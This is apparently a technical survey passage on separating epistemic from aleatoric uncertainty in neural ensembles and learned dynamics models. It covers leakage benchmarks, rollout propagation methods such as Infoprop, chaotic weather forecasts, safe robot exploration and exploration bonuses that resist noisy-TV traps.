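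De Jong and colleagues saw the opposite effect on a toy problem when they kept the number of passes through the data fixed. The networks underfitted the small training sets and overestimated the noise. Training length can therefore change the direction of the leakage.

The error score ignores how large a change is. If an aleatoric estimate rose by only 1%, but did so linearly as accuracy fell, its leakage would be 1, the worst possible value. An estimate that rose steeply and then fell back could have a leakage near zero. De Jong and colleagues suggest a rank-based score for estimates that don't relate linearly to accuracy, but that score would also ignore the size of a change.

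The score excludes one popular test, which removes a class from the training data and checks whether the epistemic estimate can identify images of that class as unfamiliar. With the entropy split, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate identified them as well as its epistemic estimate did, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.743 and 0.741 respectively (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### ImageNet and pretrained networks

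De Jong and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet from scratch. With the entropy split, both estimates were consistent: the error was 0.001 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.026 for the epistemic one. The leakage was 0.015 into the epistemic estimate but 0.947 into the aleatoric one. By their criteria, the epistemic estimate passed and the aleatoric one failed. Two alternative measures of epistemic uncertainty had leakages of 0.687 and 0.635.

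This result complicates the earlier conclusion that neither estimate is usable on ImageNet. But each correlation comes from a single run and only four points, which are either four amounts of data or four levels of label noise. If those points were independent random draws, a correlation of 0.015 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.96 to 0.96. The result is promising for the epistemic estimate, but confirming it would require more noise levels and repeated runs.

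Pretraining made the split worse on CIFAR-10. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same ImageNet weights and obtained an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Both leakage terms were above 0.9, and the epistemic estimates were very small. Starting from identical weights removes one of the main sources of disagreement between networks. Fine-tuning several dynamics models from one pretrained network should cause the same problem. Pretraining may also explain part of the difference from the results of Mucsányi and colleagues, who used pretrained networks on ImageNet.

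### Medical images

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, judged the estimates by how useful they were. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, here to outline lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the eye. The study combined four ways of modelling noise with five options for epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out, giving 19 workable combinations.

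If a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty, its aleatoric estimate should better predict where doctors disagree about an outline, and its epistemic estimate should better detect unfamiliar images. Christensen and colleagues scored each combination by the ratio of the right estimate's performance to the wrong one's, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For example, if the epistemic estimate's performance at detecting unfamiliar images were 0.8 and the aleatoric estimate's were 0.7, the score would be 0.08. They caution that this proxy doesn't directly measure dependence between the estimates, and that the task can affect the score.

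The estimate that should have performed better did so in most cases. Ensembles of five ordinary networks had the best overall combination of performance and separation. For the other methods, success at detecting unfamiliar images also depended on how they modelled noise, which should not have mattered.

In every combination that modelled epistemic uncertainty, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one. A small ratio is reasonable on familiar inputs, where a well-trained model should have little epistemic uncertainty, but the ratio was also small on unfamiliar images, where it is harder to justify. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric one did not help.

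### Whether orthogonality is fair in regression

Some of this evidence carries over to dynamics models, because memorization and underfitting can distort a variance output just as they distort class probabilities. However, the leakage figures for classifiers may not apply, because continuous states don't have the shared maximum that links the two entropy terms in classification.

The label-noise experiment needs a bigger change. In regression, adding noise while keeping the number of samples fixed increases the true epistemic uncertainty, as the σ²/n rule shows. Noise also increases it under De Jong and colleagues' definition, which is the distance between the model and the true function.

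Suppose we apply both experiments to exact Bayesian inference for a robot repeating one action, with squared error in place of accuracy. The aleatoric estimate is σ² and the epistemic estimate is σ²/n. Both are consistent, and changing n does not change the aleatoric estimate. But the epistemic estimate rises in proportion to σ², so that leakage term is 1. Exact inference, though correct, therefore has an error of 0.25, almost the same as the 0.248 of the ImageNet ensemble, whose aleatoric estimate is faulty.

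This objection doesn't refute orthogonality as de Jong and colleagues define it, because their definition applies only when the true uncertainties are unrelated. The experiment doesn't meet that condition. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, collecting four times as many samples keeps σ²/n constant, so a correct epistemic variance should stay the same. Mutual information doesn't need this correction in the simple case, because σ² cancels. Shuffled labels probably cause a milder version of the problem in classification, since they make the class probabilities harder to learn from the same number of images.

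### Regression with known answers

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid the problem by comparing each estimate with its correct value. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated new outcomes for each task by drawing a random function from a known prior, such as a Gaussian process, and adding noise of known size. Applying Bayes' rule with the same prior then gave the correct distribution over functions, apart from small numerical errors. They made 312 tasks, with different priors, noise patterns and gaps in the training data.

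If a method predicts m̂, its expected squared error, given everything the data reveal, is

σ² + V + (m̂ − m)²

where m and V are the mean and variance of the correct distribution over functions at that input. The noise σ² is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part includes V, the uncertainty that any learner would have with these data, and the squared gap between the method's prediction and the best one. If V is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.10. An ensemble whose disagreement matched V perfectly would report a tenth of it.

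Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between the estimated and correct values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate tracked V better than the full epistemic part, so the estimates tended to leave out the method's bias.

The two most accurate methods used Gaussian processes. One, SNGP, puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the network so that distant inputs keep distinct internal features. The same constraint improved other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, but it did not improve ensembles.

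The correct values of V and σ² had an average correlation of 0.42. The ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, which is slightly too low. Measured against the full epistemic part, which includes the ensemble's bias, the correlation was 0.10 too high. One tree-based method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, conclude that excess entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, at least when V is the target.

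The methods ranked differently on excess correlation and accuracy, so low excess correlation did not guarantee accuracy. Testing whether a method detects unfamiliar inputs was also an unreliable substitute for comparing its estimates with the truth. Wizgall and colleagues trained each method on white wines and tested how well it picked out red ones. When they matched the wines by distance from the training data, the ensemble did best, even though the two most accurate methods tracked the true epistemic uncertainty on white wine far better. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) likewise found that the best method depended on which common test was used, and proposed judging estimates by how well they identify a predictor's avoidable error.

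This benchmark is more relevant to engineers who use ensembles than the classification results are, and it found less entanglement. But its inputs are independent rows of a table, so it doesn't cover a robot whose actions determine which data it collects. Its main score also depends only on how the estimates are ranked, so a method could be wrong by a factor of ten everywhere and still get a perfect score.

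### Tests on simulated dynamics

Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) write in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* that uncertainty has received much less attention in dynamical systems than in ordinary supervised learning. The experiments that come closest to testing dynamics models check only part of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) reports a test with known noise on the system ẋ = x(1 + sin x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The training data were 100 noisy trajectories of 51 points each. When the true noise variance was 0.5, a Bayesian neural network trained with squared error estimated it as 1.87, and the paper's corrected method estimated it as 1.06. When the true variance was 8, the estimates were 11.63 and 10.55. The correction reduced the error, but both methods still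 overestimated the noise. The experiment did not test the epistemic estimate, and the noise was in the measurements, not in the motion itself.

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) varies the noise in the motion but measures only prediction accuracy. Yi and Bessa used known noise in their simulations of materials under load, and they point out that the noise in standard regression data sets is unknown. However, their simulations did not involve choosing actions, and they did not vary noise and data separately to test for leakage between the two estimates.

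A decisive test could use a simulated robot that an experimenter can reset to any state. Running the same action from the same state a thousand times would give the true average outcome and, for normal noise, the true variance to within about 5%. The experimenter would also train the ensemble repeatedly, each time on freshly simulated data, to find the typical error of its average prediction. With twenty repeats, the mean squared error at any one state would be uncertain by roughly 30%, so the comparison should pool many similar states.

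The table shows how the correct values should respond in the simple case of one repeated action. Variances are in square centimetres.

| Condition | Noise σ (cm) | Strides n | Correct aleatoric variance | Correct epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Five times the data | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Twice the noise | 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Twice the noise, four times the data | 2 | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |

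The last row is the fairest test of whether noise leaks into the epistemic estimate. If disagreement rises there but the ensemble's actual error does not, the rise is leakage. In the second row, any change in the aleatoric estimate would show that epistemic uncertainty is leaking into it. Real networks won't follow the σ²/n rule exactly, so measured errors should replace the values in the last column.

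Another condition should make the average outcome harder to learn without changing the noise, for example by replacing a gradual change from concrete to ice with narrow strips of each. If the aleatoric estimate rises, it includes bias as well as noise. The experimenter should repeat all the conditions with shorter and longer training, since training length can reverse the direction of the error.

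The noise should also vary in shape. *Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (2025) notes that real randomness often doesn't follow a normal distribution, and a foot that either grips or slips gives two separate groups of outcomes. Hiding the friction reading from the networks would produce such noise in a known amount. If the reading is then restored, the same variation should count as epistemic until the networks learn to use the reading.

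The results should give each estimate as a ratio to its correct value, separately for well-known and poorly known parts of the yard. An average over the whole yard could look accurate even if the ensemble's uncertainty was too high on concrete and too low on ice.

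## Uncertainty over many predicted steps

A robot's dynamics model may predict only one stride at a time. To predict where the robot will be after ten strides, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, which produces a trajectory called a rollout. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty at each step isn't enough to separate them over the whole rollout, because the two accumulate differently.

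### A ten-step example

Suppose that a system with one state variable follows

s′ = as + w

where a is an unknown constant and w is fresh noise with variance 0.01 at every step. An ensemble of two networks starts from s = 1. One network has learned a = 0.9 and the other a = 1.1, and both have learned the correct noise variance.

After n steps, a network's mean prediction is aⁿ. The noise from earlier steps also passes through the dynamics, so the variance around that mean is

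0.01 × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

Applying the law of total variance to the state after n steps gives these values:

| Steps | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate | Noise variance if a = 0.9 | Noise variance if a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 10.9 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 2.11 |

The two parts are equal after one step, but after ten the epistemic part is eight times as large as the aleatoric part. Summing ten one-step values would have given 0.10 for each. Independent noise partly cancels from step to step, whereas an error in *a* shifts the prediction in the same direction every time.

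The last two columns show that the networks' predictions of the accumulated effect of noise after ten steps differ by a factor of six, even though they predict the same noise in a single step. The aleatoric estimate of 0.16 is an average of two values that depend on the unknown a, so learning a would change it. If the system started from s = 0, both networks would predict a mean of zero at every step, so the epistemic estimate would stay at zero even though their predictions of the accumulated noise still differed.

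When a network learns bias as noise, its uncertainty estimates also become less accurate over a rollout. In the earlier example of polished and rough ice, the networks learned a variance of 0.10 per stride, most of it due to bias. If the robot walks along a polished strip, every stride slides 0.3 m further than predicted, which adds up to 3 m after ten strides. The model treats these errors as independent noise and predicts a standard deviation of only 1 m.

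### Keeping or redrawing the network

Chua and colleagues simulate rollouts by trajectory sampling. They make many copies of the current state, called particles, and move each one forward by drawing its next state from one network's predicted distribution. In the TS1 variant, every particle gets a randomly chosen network at each step. In TS∞, a particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout.

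TS∞ keeps epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separate. Particles that share a network differ only because of noise, so the variance among each network's particles, averaged over the networks, is the aleatoric estimate. The variance between the networks' particle means is the epistemic estimate. TS∞ also fits the assumption that the true dynamics are fixed. If a is a constant, no real trajectory follows a = 0.9 on one step and a = 1.1 on the next.

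Under TS1, each particle's path mixes the networks, so particles can no longer be grouped by network. The total variance in the ten-step example also falls, from 1.42 under TS∞ to 0.21 under TS1, because particles stay closer together when they keep switching between the two values of *a*. Half of the 0.21 comes from switching networks and half from noise.

If the true value of a is 1, the real system's variance after ten steps is 0.10. TS1 therefore overestimates the system's randomness by a factor of two, and underestimates the total uncertainty about where the system will be, giving only about a seventh of it.

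Yet the choice made little difference to controller performance in Chua and colleagues' experiments, which also tested simpler methods, such as following only the mean prediction or replacing the particles with a normal distribution at each step. The type of dynamics model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty, although normal distributions were unreliable on the half-cheetah running task. The experiments measured reward, which a planner can collect without separating the two uncertainties, so they don't show that TS1 is good enough for a robot that explores where epistemic uncertainty is high.

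Using too few particles can also make the epistemic estimate too high. The average of N particles that share a network still contains some noise, which adds about 1/N of the aleatoric variance to the estimate. Chua and colleagues found 20 particles sufficient for control. With five networks, each gets four particles, so the epistemic estimate would include about a quarter of the aleatoric variance unless an engineer corrected for it.

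### Separate weights for two kinds of risk

Depeweg and colleagues use the same principle with a Bayesian neural network. They draw M sets of weights, hold each set fixed, and simulate N rollouts with fresh noise. In one of their experiments, M was 50, N was 25 and each rollout lasted 100 steps. With 25 rollouts per set of weights, sampling noise adds about 4% of the aleatoric variance to the epistemic estimate.

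They apply the split to the cost of each step instead of to the state itself, which avoids having to compare variances in different units. If cₜ is the cost at step t, C is the total cost and θ is a set of weights, the controller minimizes

E[C] + ∑ₜ √( β² Var_θ(E[cₜ | θ]) + γ² E_θ[Var(cₜ | θ)] )

The terms under the square root are the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the cost. A large β therefore makes the controller avoid epistemic risk, and a large γ makes it avoid noise. Setting β = γ gives the usual penalty on total uncertainty, and if both are zero, the controller ignores risk.

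Depeweg and colleagues also show that the epistemic variance, summed over the steps, equals the expected squared gap between the true average cost and the predicted one. The proof assumes that the true weights are a random draw from the model's posterior distribution. If all the draws share a bias, this assumption fails, and the controller could assign low epistemic variance to a plan whose real cost is much higher than predicted.

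They tested the criterion on two simulators. One, the industrial benchmark, imitates a plant with three controls, called velocity, gain and shift. The 30,000 training transitions came from an existing controller that tried to keep velocity and gain between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, which left much of the range unexplored. A new controller that ignored risk did badly. In an example rollout, its real cost moved away from the model's prediction after about 20 steps.

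Penalizing epistemic risk alone gave the best trade-off between average cost and prediction error on this benchmark. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the predicted and real costs were similar, and the real cost was lower than that of the controller that ignored risk. Raising β above 4 reduced the prediction error but increased the cost. Any penalty on noise made the results worse. A simpler method that penalized distance from the training data showed a similar pattern but a worse trade-off.

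The second simulator modeled a wind turbine, with about 5,000 training transitions. The best trade-offs came from a strong aversion to noise (γ = 7.5). Depeweg and colleagues explain that the noisy states are those in which turbulence strongly affects the turbine's cost.

These opposite results are a good argument for using two weights instead of one. They don't show how to choose the weights, because the comparison tested each controller on the simulator that stood in for the real system. An engineer with only a batch of recordings couldn't run that comparison safely.

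### Infoprop: removing epistemic noise from a rollout

Planning under risk requires rollouts that spread out when the model is unsure. A reinforcement-learning agent that trains on rollouts instead needs them to resemble what the real system would do. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht et al.) introduces Infoprop for this second purpose. It starts from the observation that trajectory sampling with a new network at each step, as in the TS1 example above, adds randomness that the real system doesn't have.

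Infoprop begins by fusing the networks' predictions into one estimate of the real system. For one state variable, with M networks predicting means mᵢ and variances vᵢ, the fused variance v* and mean m* are

v* = 1 / ( (1/M) ∑ 1/vᵢ )

m* = v* × (1/M) ∑ mᵢ/vᵢ

Each network's weight is proportional to its precision, the inverse of its variance. If two networks predict means of 1.0 and 1.2 with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the fused mean is 1.04 and the fused variance is 0.016. Simple averages would give 1.1 and 0.025.

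Infoprop combines the networks' predictions with a method called covariance intersection, which does not divide the variance by the number of networks. That division would be appropriate for independent measurements, but the predictions are correlated to an unknown degree because the networks learned from much the same data. If five networks each predict a variance of 0.04, the fused variance is still 0.04.

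The next step estimates the epistemic variance d as the average squared distance between the networks' means and m*. Infoprop then draws a next state ŝ from a randomly chosen network, as TS1 does. It treats ŝ as a measurement of the real next state, corrupted by epistemic error of variance d. The correction is a Kalman update, a standard way of combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

K = v* / (v* + d)

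Infoprop draws the next state of the rollout from a normal distribution with mean m* + K(ŝ − m*) and variance (1 − K)v*. In the ten-step example, the first step has m* = 1, v* = 0.01 and d = 0.01, so K is 0.5. If the chosen network produces ŝ = 1.2, the next state's distribution has mean 1.1, halfway between ŝ and the fused mean m*, and variance 0.005.

Averaged over all draws of ŝ, the next state has mean m* and variance v*, so the epistemic noise is gone. After ten steps the rollouts have a variance of 0.10, which is correct if a is 1. If a is 1.1, the real system has a mean of 2.59 and a variance of 0.27, so the Infoprop rollouts are too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

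### Measuring the loss and deciding when to stop

Drawing directly from the fused distribution would give the same spread of next states, but using ŝ lets Infoprop measure how much epistemic error has corrupted the rollout. If the networks agree perfectly, d is zero, K is 1 and ŝ determines the next state. If they disagree, some uncertainty remains after the update. Infoprop measures it as entropy in bits, with states rounded to a chosen resolution. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this entropy the information loss, and prove that the loss over a rollout is the sum of the losses at each step.

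With a resolution of 0.01, the first step of the ten-step example loses about 4.9 bits. If d were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the loss would be about 2.0 bits.

Two rules end a rollout:

- The loss in a single step exceeds a limit λ₁. The states and actions below this limit form the certain set, where the method treats the model as accurate enough to use.
- The total loss since the start of the rollout exceeds a second limit, λ₂.

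Infoprop computes both limits from the losses on the recorded transitions and updates them whenever the model is retrained. In the experiments, λ₁ was the 99th percentile of those losses and λ₂ was 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile were 0.1 bits, a rollout could lose 10 bits in total, which would allow 20 steps at 0.5 bits each. Infoprop applies the rules to each state variable separately and stops the rollout as soon as the loss for any variable exceeds its limit.

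Other recent methods also use uncertainty to set rollout length. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) removes the fixed maximum length and stops a rollout when epistemic uncertainty passes a chosen quantile of its values on the training data. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets its threshold to the uncertainty observed at a chosen number of steps ahead, near the end of an initial training phase. Both compare the threshold with the uncertainty at the current step rather than a running total. In the ten-step example, a one-step limit of 0.02 would not stop a rollout that stays near s = 1, where the disagreement is 0.01 at each step.

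Infoprop's running total would eventually stop that rollout, but it doesn't measure how the dynamics amplify an error after it occurs. It counts a lost bit the same whether the system corrects small deviations or magnifies them.

### What Infoprop assumes and how well it works

Infoprop rests on two assumptions about the certain set. The predicted variances must not understate the noise, and the bias must be negligible.

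Overfitting can violate the first assumption, and precision weighting makes the consequences worse. Suppose one network correctly predicts a variance of 0.01, while another has overfit its data and predicts 0.0001. The overconfident network gets almost all the weight, so the fused variance is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the true value.

The second assumption is harder to check, because Infoprop identifies the certain set from the networks' predictions. On the strips of ice, where the networks share a bias, it would estimate little information loss and continue the rollout.

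Even visible disagreement has a limited effect, because the method treats the fused mean as exact. The variance left after the Kalman update is v*d / (v* + d), which can never exceed the noise variance v*. If the networks' means differ from the fused mean by about 1 m and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the remaining variance is 0.0001 m². If they differ by only 2 cm but the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the remaining variance is almost four times as large. The first rule could therefore accept the case with 1 m of disagreement and reject the one with 2 cm, although the model's prediction is much less reliable in the 1 m case.

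Frauenknecht and colleagues support both assumptions with a simulated random walk. They trained an ensemble of five very small networks and compared 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with the real process. The Infoprop rollouts showed no substantial bias and were slightly more random than the real ones, as they should be if the networks don't understate the noise. The trajectory-sampling rollouts spread out too far. These results are encouraging, but a network has few ways to be biased when it models a random walk.

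A harder test used hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after 120,000 steps of real interaction. For one state variable, 20-step Infoprop rollouts stayed much closer to the real distribution than trajectory sampling did. With the stopping rules on, Infoprop rollouts of up to 100 steps remained consistent with the real data. MACURA, an earlier method that stops rollouts based on one-step uncertainty, did well at first but not over 100 steps.

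Frauenknecht and colleagues then trained agents on these rollouts. On four simulated robots, the agents performed as well as or better than those trained with MACURA, and clearly better than those trained with Model-Based Policy Optimization, which fixes the length of rollouts in advance. The average rollout was also much longer than with either method, except on the four-legged ant. The ant's rollouts grew shorter during training, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting its earliest data.

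On a fifth robot, the humanoid, learning became unstable late in training even though the rollouts still matched the real data. The likely cause was the agent overfitting to its predictions of future reward. An experiment on hopper supports this explanation. Lowering the first limit from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the cleanest data but made learning unstable, and layer normalization, a standard change to the agent's networks, fixed the problem. An agent's score is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a method separates the two uncertainties.

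These comparisons show that Infoprop produces more realistic training data than redrawing the network at each step, but none of them included rollouts that keep the same network throughout. Judging risk, however, requires the spread that Infoprop removes, and the information loss only partly replaces it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter on Infoprop's rollouts. It stops a rollout when the total information loss reaches the limit, but doesn't count this as a failure.

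### Forecasts of a chaotic system

Weather researchers have long needed to know which source of uncertainty matters at which forecast time. They often use the Lorenz 1996 system, a simple simulation of the atmosphere in which small differences grow quickly. It has eight slow variables arranged in a circle, each linked to 32 fast ones. A forecast model receives only the slow variables and must learn the average effect of the fast ones. Variation around that average is aleatoric for that model, like ice that a robot cannot detect. One unit of simulated time corresponds to about five days of weather.

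Mansfield and Christensen (2026), in *Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty quantification in weather and climate models*, trained a small Bayesian neural network on 800 examples of this effect. They ran forecasts with the predicted noise, with random draws of the weights, or with both. Over the first few days, forecasts with noise alone spread out almost exactly as much as forecasts with both, so epistemic uncertainty was small enough to ignore.

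When the noise was drawn independently at each step, the spread of the forecasts was smaller than their actual errors. The spread closely matched the errors when each step's noise had a correlation of 0.985 with the previous step's. The fast variables don't reset at every step, so their effect persists. In a simple running sum, noise with this correlation eventually accumulates about 130 times as much variance as independent noise of the same size. The effect of unseen ice also persists, because a robot that slips on one stride is likely to be on ice for the next. A dynamics model with accurate one-step noise can therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty over ten steps.

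For long simulations, Mansfield and Christensen drew the weights once and kept them fixed, as in TS∞. They measured the fraction of time that the system spent in one of two wave patterns, using 50 simulations from each of ten starting points. After 200 time units, or about three years, the spread due to noise was already narrower than the spread due to the weights. It had narrowed further after 1,000 because noise averages out over a long run. The spread due to the weights stayed about the same, since a wrong set of weights shifts the result permanently. Simulations with noise alone understated the uncertainty, and when the researchers changed the external forcing, these simulations could miss the true answer altogether.

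The short-term result needs some caution because those forecasts redrew the weights instead of holding each draw fixed, which lets errors partly cancel, as in TS1. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026), in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, held each draw fixed, using a cubic curve with four uncertain coefficients in place of a neural network. The spread due to the coefficients was still negligible at first, and became noticeable only after about three time units, or 15 days, when chaos had amplified the small differences. This supports the conclusion that epistemic uncertainty matters little early in a forecast if the data constrain the model well, which they do not for a robot that has just begun exploring.

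Kühbacher and colleagues also measured how the sources of uncertainty interact. They started from 300 states, made 20 slightly altered copies of each, and ran every copy with 20 different random versions of the model. They then split the variance into the separate effects of the starting state and the model, plus an interaction term for variance that arises only from their combination. In every model with a random component, the interaction soon became the largest term and accounted for most of the variance from then on.

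The law of total variance has no such third term. When it is used to split a rollout's variance between weights and noise, the aleatoric part includes their interaction. In the ten-step example, noise alone contributes 0.13 of the aleatoric estimate of 0.16, and the other 0.03 arises because the effect of the noise depends on a.

The total spread of forecasts in the Lorenz system also has a limit, because they can't spread any further once they cover all the states that the system normally visits. More uncertainty about the model makes the forecasts reach this limit sooner but doesn't raise it. At long horizons, the total spread is therefore a poor measure of how well the model has learned the dynamics.

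## Safe exploration with separate uncertainties

An exploring robot uses its uncertainty in both its objective and its safety constraint. A bonus in the objective draws it toward states and actions where it can learn, and the constraint keeps it away from those where it might come to harm. The bonus should use only epistemic uncertainty, because more data won't reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The constraint should count both kinds, but only the epistemic part of its safety margin can shrink as data accumulate. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which can justify gathering information or restricting what a system does, and aleatoric uncertainty, which can require robust control even after more data are collected.

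### Two paths beside a drop

Suppose the robot can take either of two paths along the top of a drop, one gravel and one ice. On both, its model predicts that the next stride will end 0.5 m from the edge, with a total standard deviation of 0.3 m. The safety rule requires a distance of at least two standard deviations, or 0.6 m, so it blocks both paths.

The robot has rarely walked on gravel, so most of its uncertainty there is epistemic. On ice, where it has walked many times, most of the uncertainty is noise. Suppose it collects enough data on each surface to cut the epistemic variance to a tenth of its current value. It has to collect this data away from the drop, for example on a patch of the same gravel in the middle of the yard. The table gives standard deviations and distances in metres.

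| Path | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel, before | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Gravel, after | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Ice, before | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ice, after | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The gravel path opens and the ice path rightly stays closed. The rule allows a total variance of at most 0.25² = 0.0625, and the noise on ice alone has a variance of 0.08, so no amount of data could open that path. Even with a perfect model of the ice, the robot would go over the edge on about 3.9% of strides. The area open to the robot grows as it learns. The safety filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* becomes less restrictive during training in the same way.

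Adding the two variances is correct for a single stride. Before the robot collects the extra data, the chance of going over the edge under its model is 4.8% on either path. Over 20 strides, the chance of at least one fall is about 14% on gravel and 54% on ice, if the robot returns to the same distance from the edge before each stride and doesn't update its model. On gravel, most of the risk comes from an error that persists from stride to stride, so a few safe strides make the next ones more likely to be safe. A constraint on a whole walk therefore needs the two variances separately.

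*CAPSULE* (2026) builds its safety barrier on total uncertainty, which combines ensemble disagreement with the average predicted noise. It trains the ensemble on recorded data before the agent learns its task. If the ensemble then stays fixed, the margin can't shrink, and the agent would still be unable to take the gravel path. The predicted noise depends only on the state, because it is hard to estimate from few samples how noise varies with both state and action. Such a model would predict as much noise for a short, careful step on ice as for a long stride.

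### What mislabelling costs

Suppose the model has the correct total uncertainty for gravel but attributes most of it to noise, as happens when a network's noise estimate absorbs its own bias. The rule still gives the right answer for the next stride. But the robot has no reason to visit the gravel, as with the earlier strips of ice, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. An engineer who trusted the estimates would conclude that the path can never open.

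Counting the noise on ice as epistemic is more dangerous. The bonus sends the robot onto the ice. If the epistemic estimate stays high despite the data the robot collects there, the path beside the drop stays closed, but the robot keeps returning to ice elsewhere in the yard.

It is worse if the epistemic estimate shrinks while the noise estimate stays too low, at 0.10 m. This could happen in networks that have memorized their training data. The total uncertainty then falls to about 0.10 m, and the rule lets the robot come within 0.2 m of the edge. Since the real noise is 0.28 m, about 24% of strides predicted to end 0.2 m from the edge would go over it.

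An engineer can catch this mistake by comparing the total with the errors on new strides before reducing the margin. On ice, those errors would still have a standard deviation of about 0.28 m.

### Noisy televisions

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes two versions of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck watching noise. In the first, the television is already on. In the second, the agent has a remote control, so its own actions produce the noise.

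One early remedy predicts only those features of an image that the agent's actions can affect, so it ignores a television playing in the background. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) explain in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* that this fails when the agent has the remote control, because the noise then counts as something the agent can affect by switching the channel.

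Mavor-Parker and colleagues start from the standard breakdown of expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance, where variance means how much the prediction depends on the particular training data. The agent should seek out the variance but observes only the sum of all three. Their solution is to train a network with a variance output v and subtract it from the error:

reward = (s′ − m)² − ηv

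where m is the predicted mean and η is a weight. In simulated mazes of four and six rooms, this agent and one rewarded for plain prediction error explored about equally well. After the researchers added a television that the agent could switch on, only the agent with the subtraction explored much of the maze.

The subtraction removes too much when v includes bias. With η = 1 and v equal to the average squared error, the expected reward is zero whether the remaining error comes from noise or a poor fit. On the strips of polished and rough ice, the agent would get no reward for studying a pattern it could still learn.

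### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, rewarded an agent for the variance among five networks' predictions. The networks started from different weights and trained on different resamples of the data, and none predicted a variance. Unlike a reward based on squared prediction error, this one fades as the agent repeats a noisy transition, because the networks converge on the average outcome.

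The first test of disagreement as an exploration reward used handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept giving a higher reward for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a three-dimensional maze, agents using the two rewards did about equally well, but disagreement did better when the maze contained a television with a remote control. Disagreement also did better on Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action. Estimating disagreement with dropout instead of an ensemble worked less well on those games.

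Pathak and colleagues also used the disagreement reward to train a real robot arm to explore objects on a table. On objects it had not seen before, about 67% of its actions touched one, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. Part of this gap may come from the training method. The disagreement reward doesn't depend on the real next state, so the researchers could calculate directly how changing an action would change the reward. The arm trained on prediction error had to learn this by trial and error.

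Networks without variance outputs may be enough for an exploration bonus, but not for a safety constraint, because they can't represent noise. With such networks, the two-standard-deviation rule would let the robot walk right along the edge after many strides on ice.

### Rewarding falling error

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a bonus that doesn't require an explicit split. Its method, learning progress monitoring, rewards the agent when prediction error falls, an idea that Schmidhuber had already suggested in 1991. Alongside the dynamics model, it trains an error model, a second network that predicts how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

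expected log error before the update − log error now

where the error is the mean squared error of the prediction.

We can apply this to the gravel and ice, where the average squared error starts at 0.09 m² on both. Suppose one update removes all the epistemic uncertainty. On gravel the error falls to 0.01, for an average reward of ln 9, or about 2.2. On ice it falls only to 0.08, for a reward of about 0.12. After that, neither surface gives any reward on average. An agent rewarded for prediction error would have no preference at first and would then prefer the ice.

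Individual rewards can vary a lot when the state has few dimensions. With one state variable and normally distributed errors, the log squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, as large as the average reward on gravel. Averaging over thousands of pixels removes most of this variation if the errors are largely independent, so the method should suit images better than robot states with few variables.

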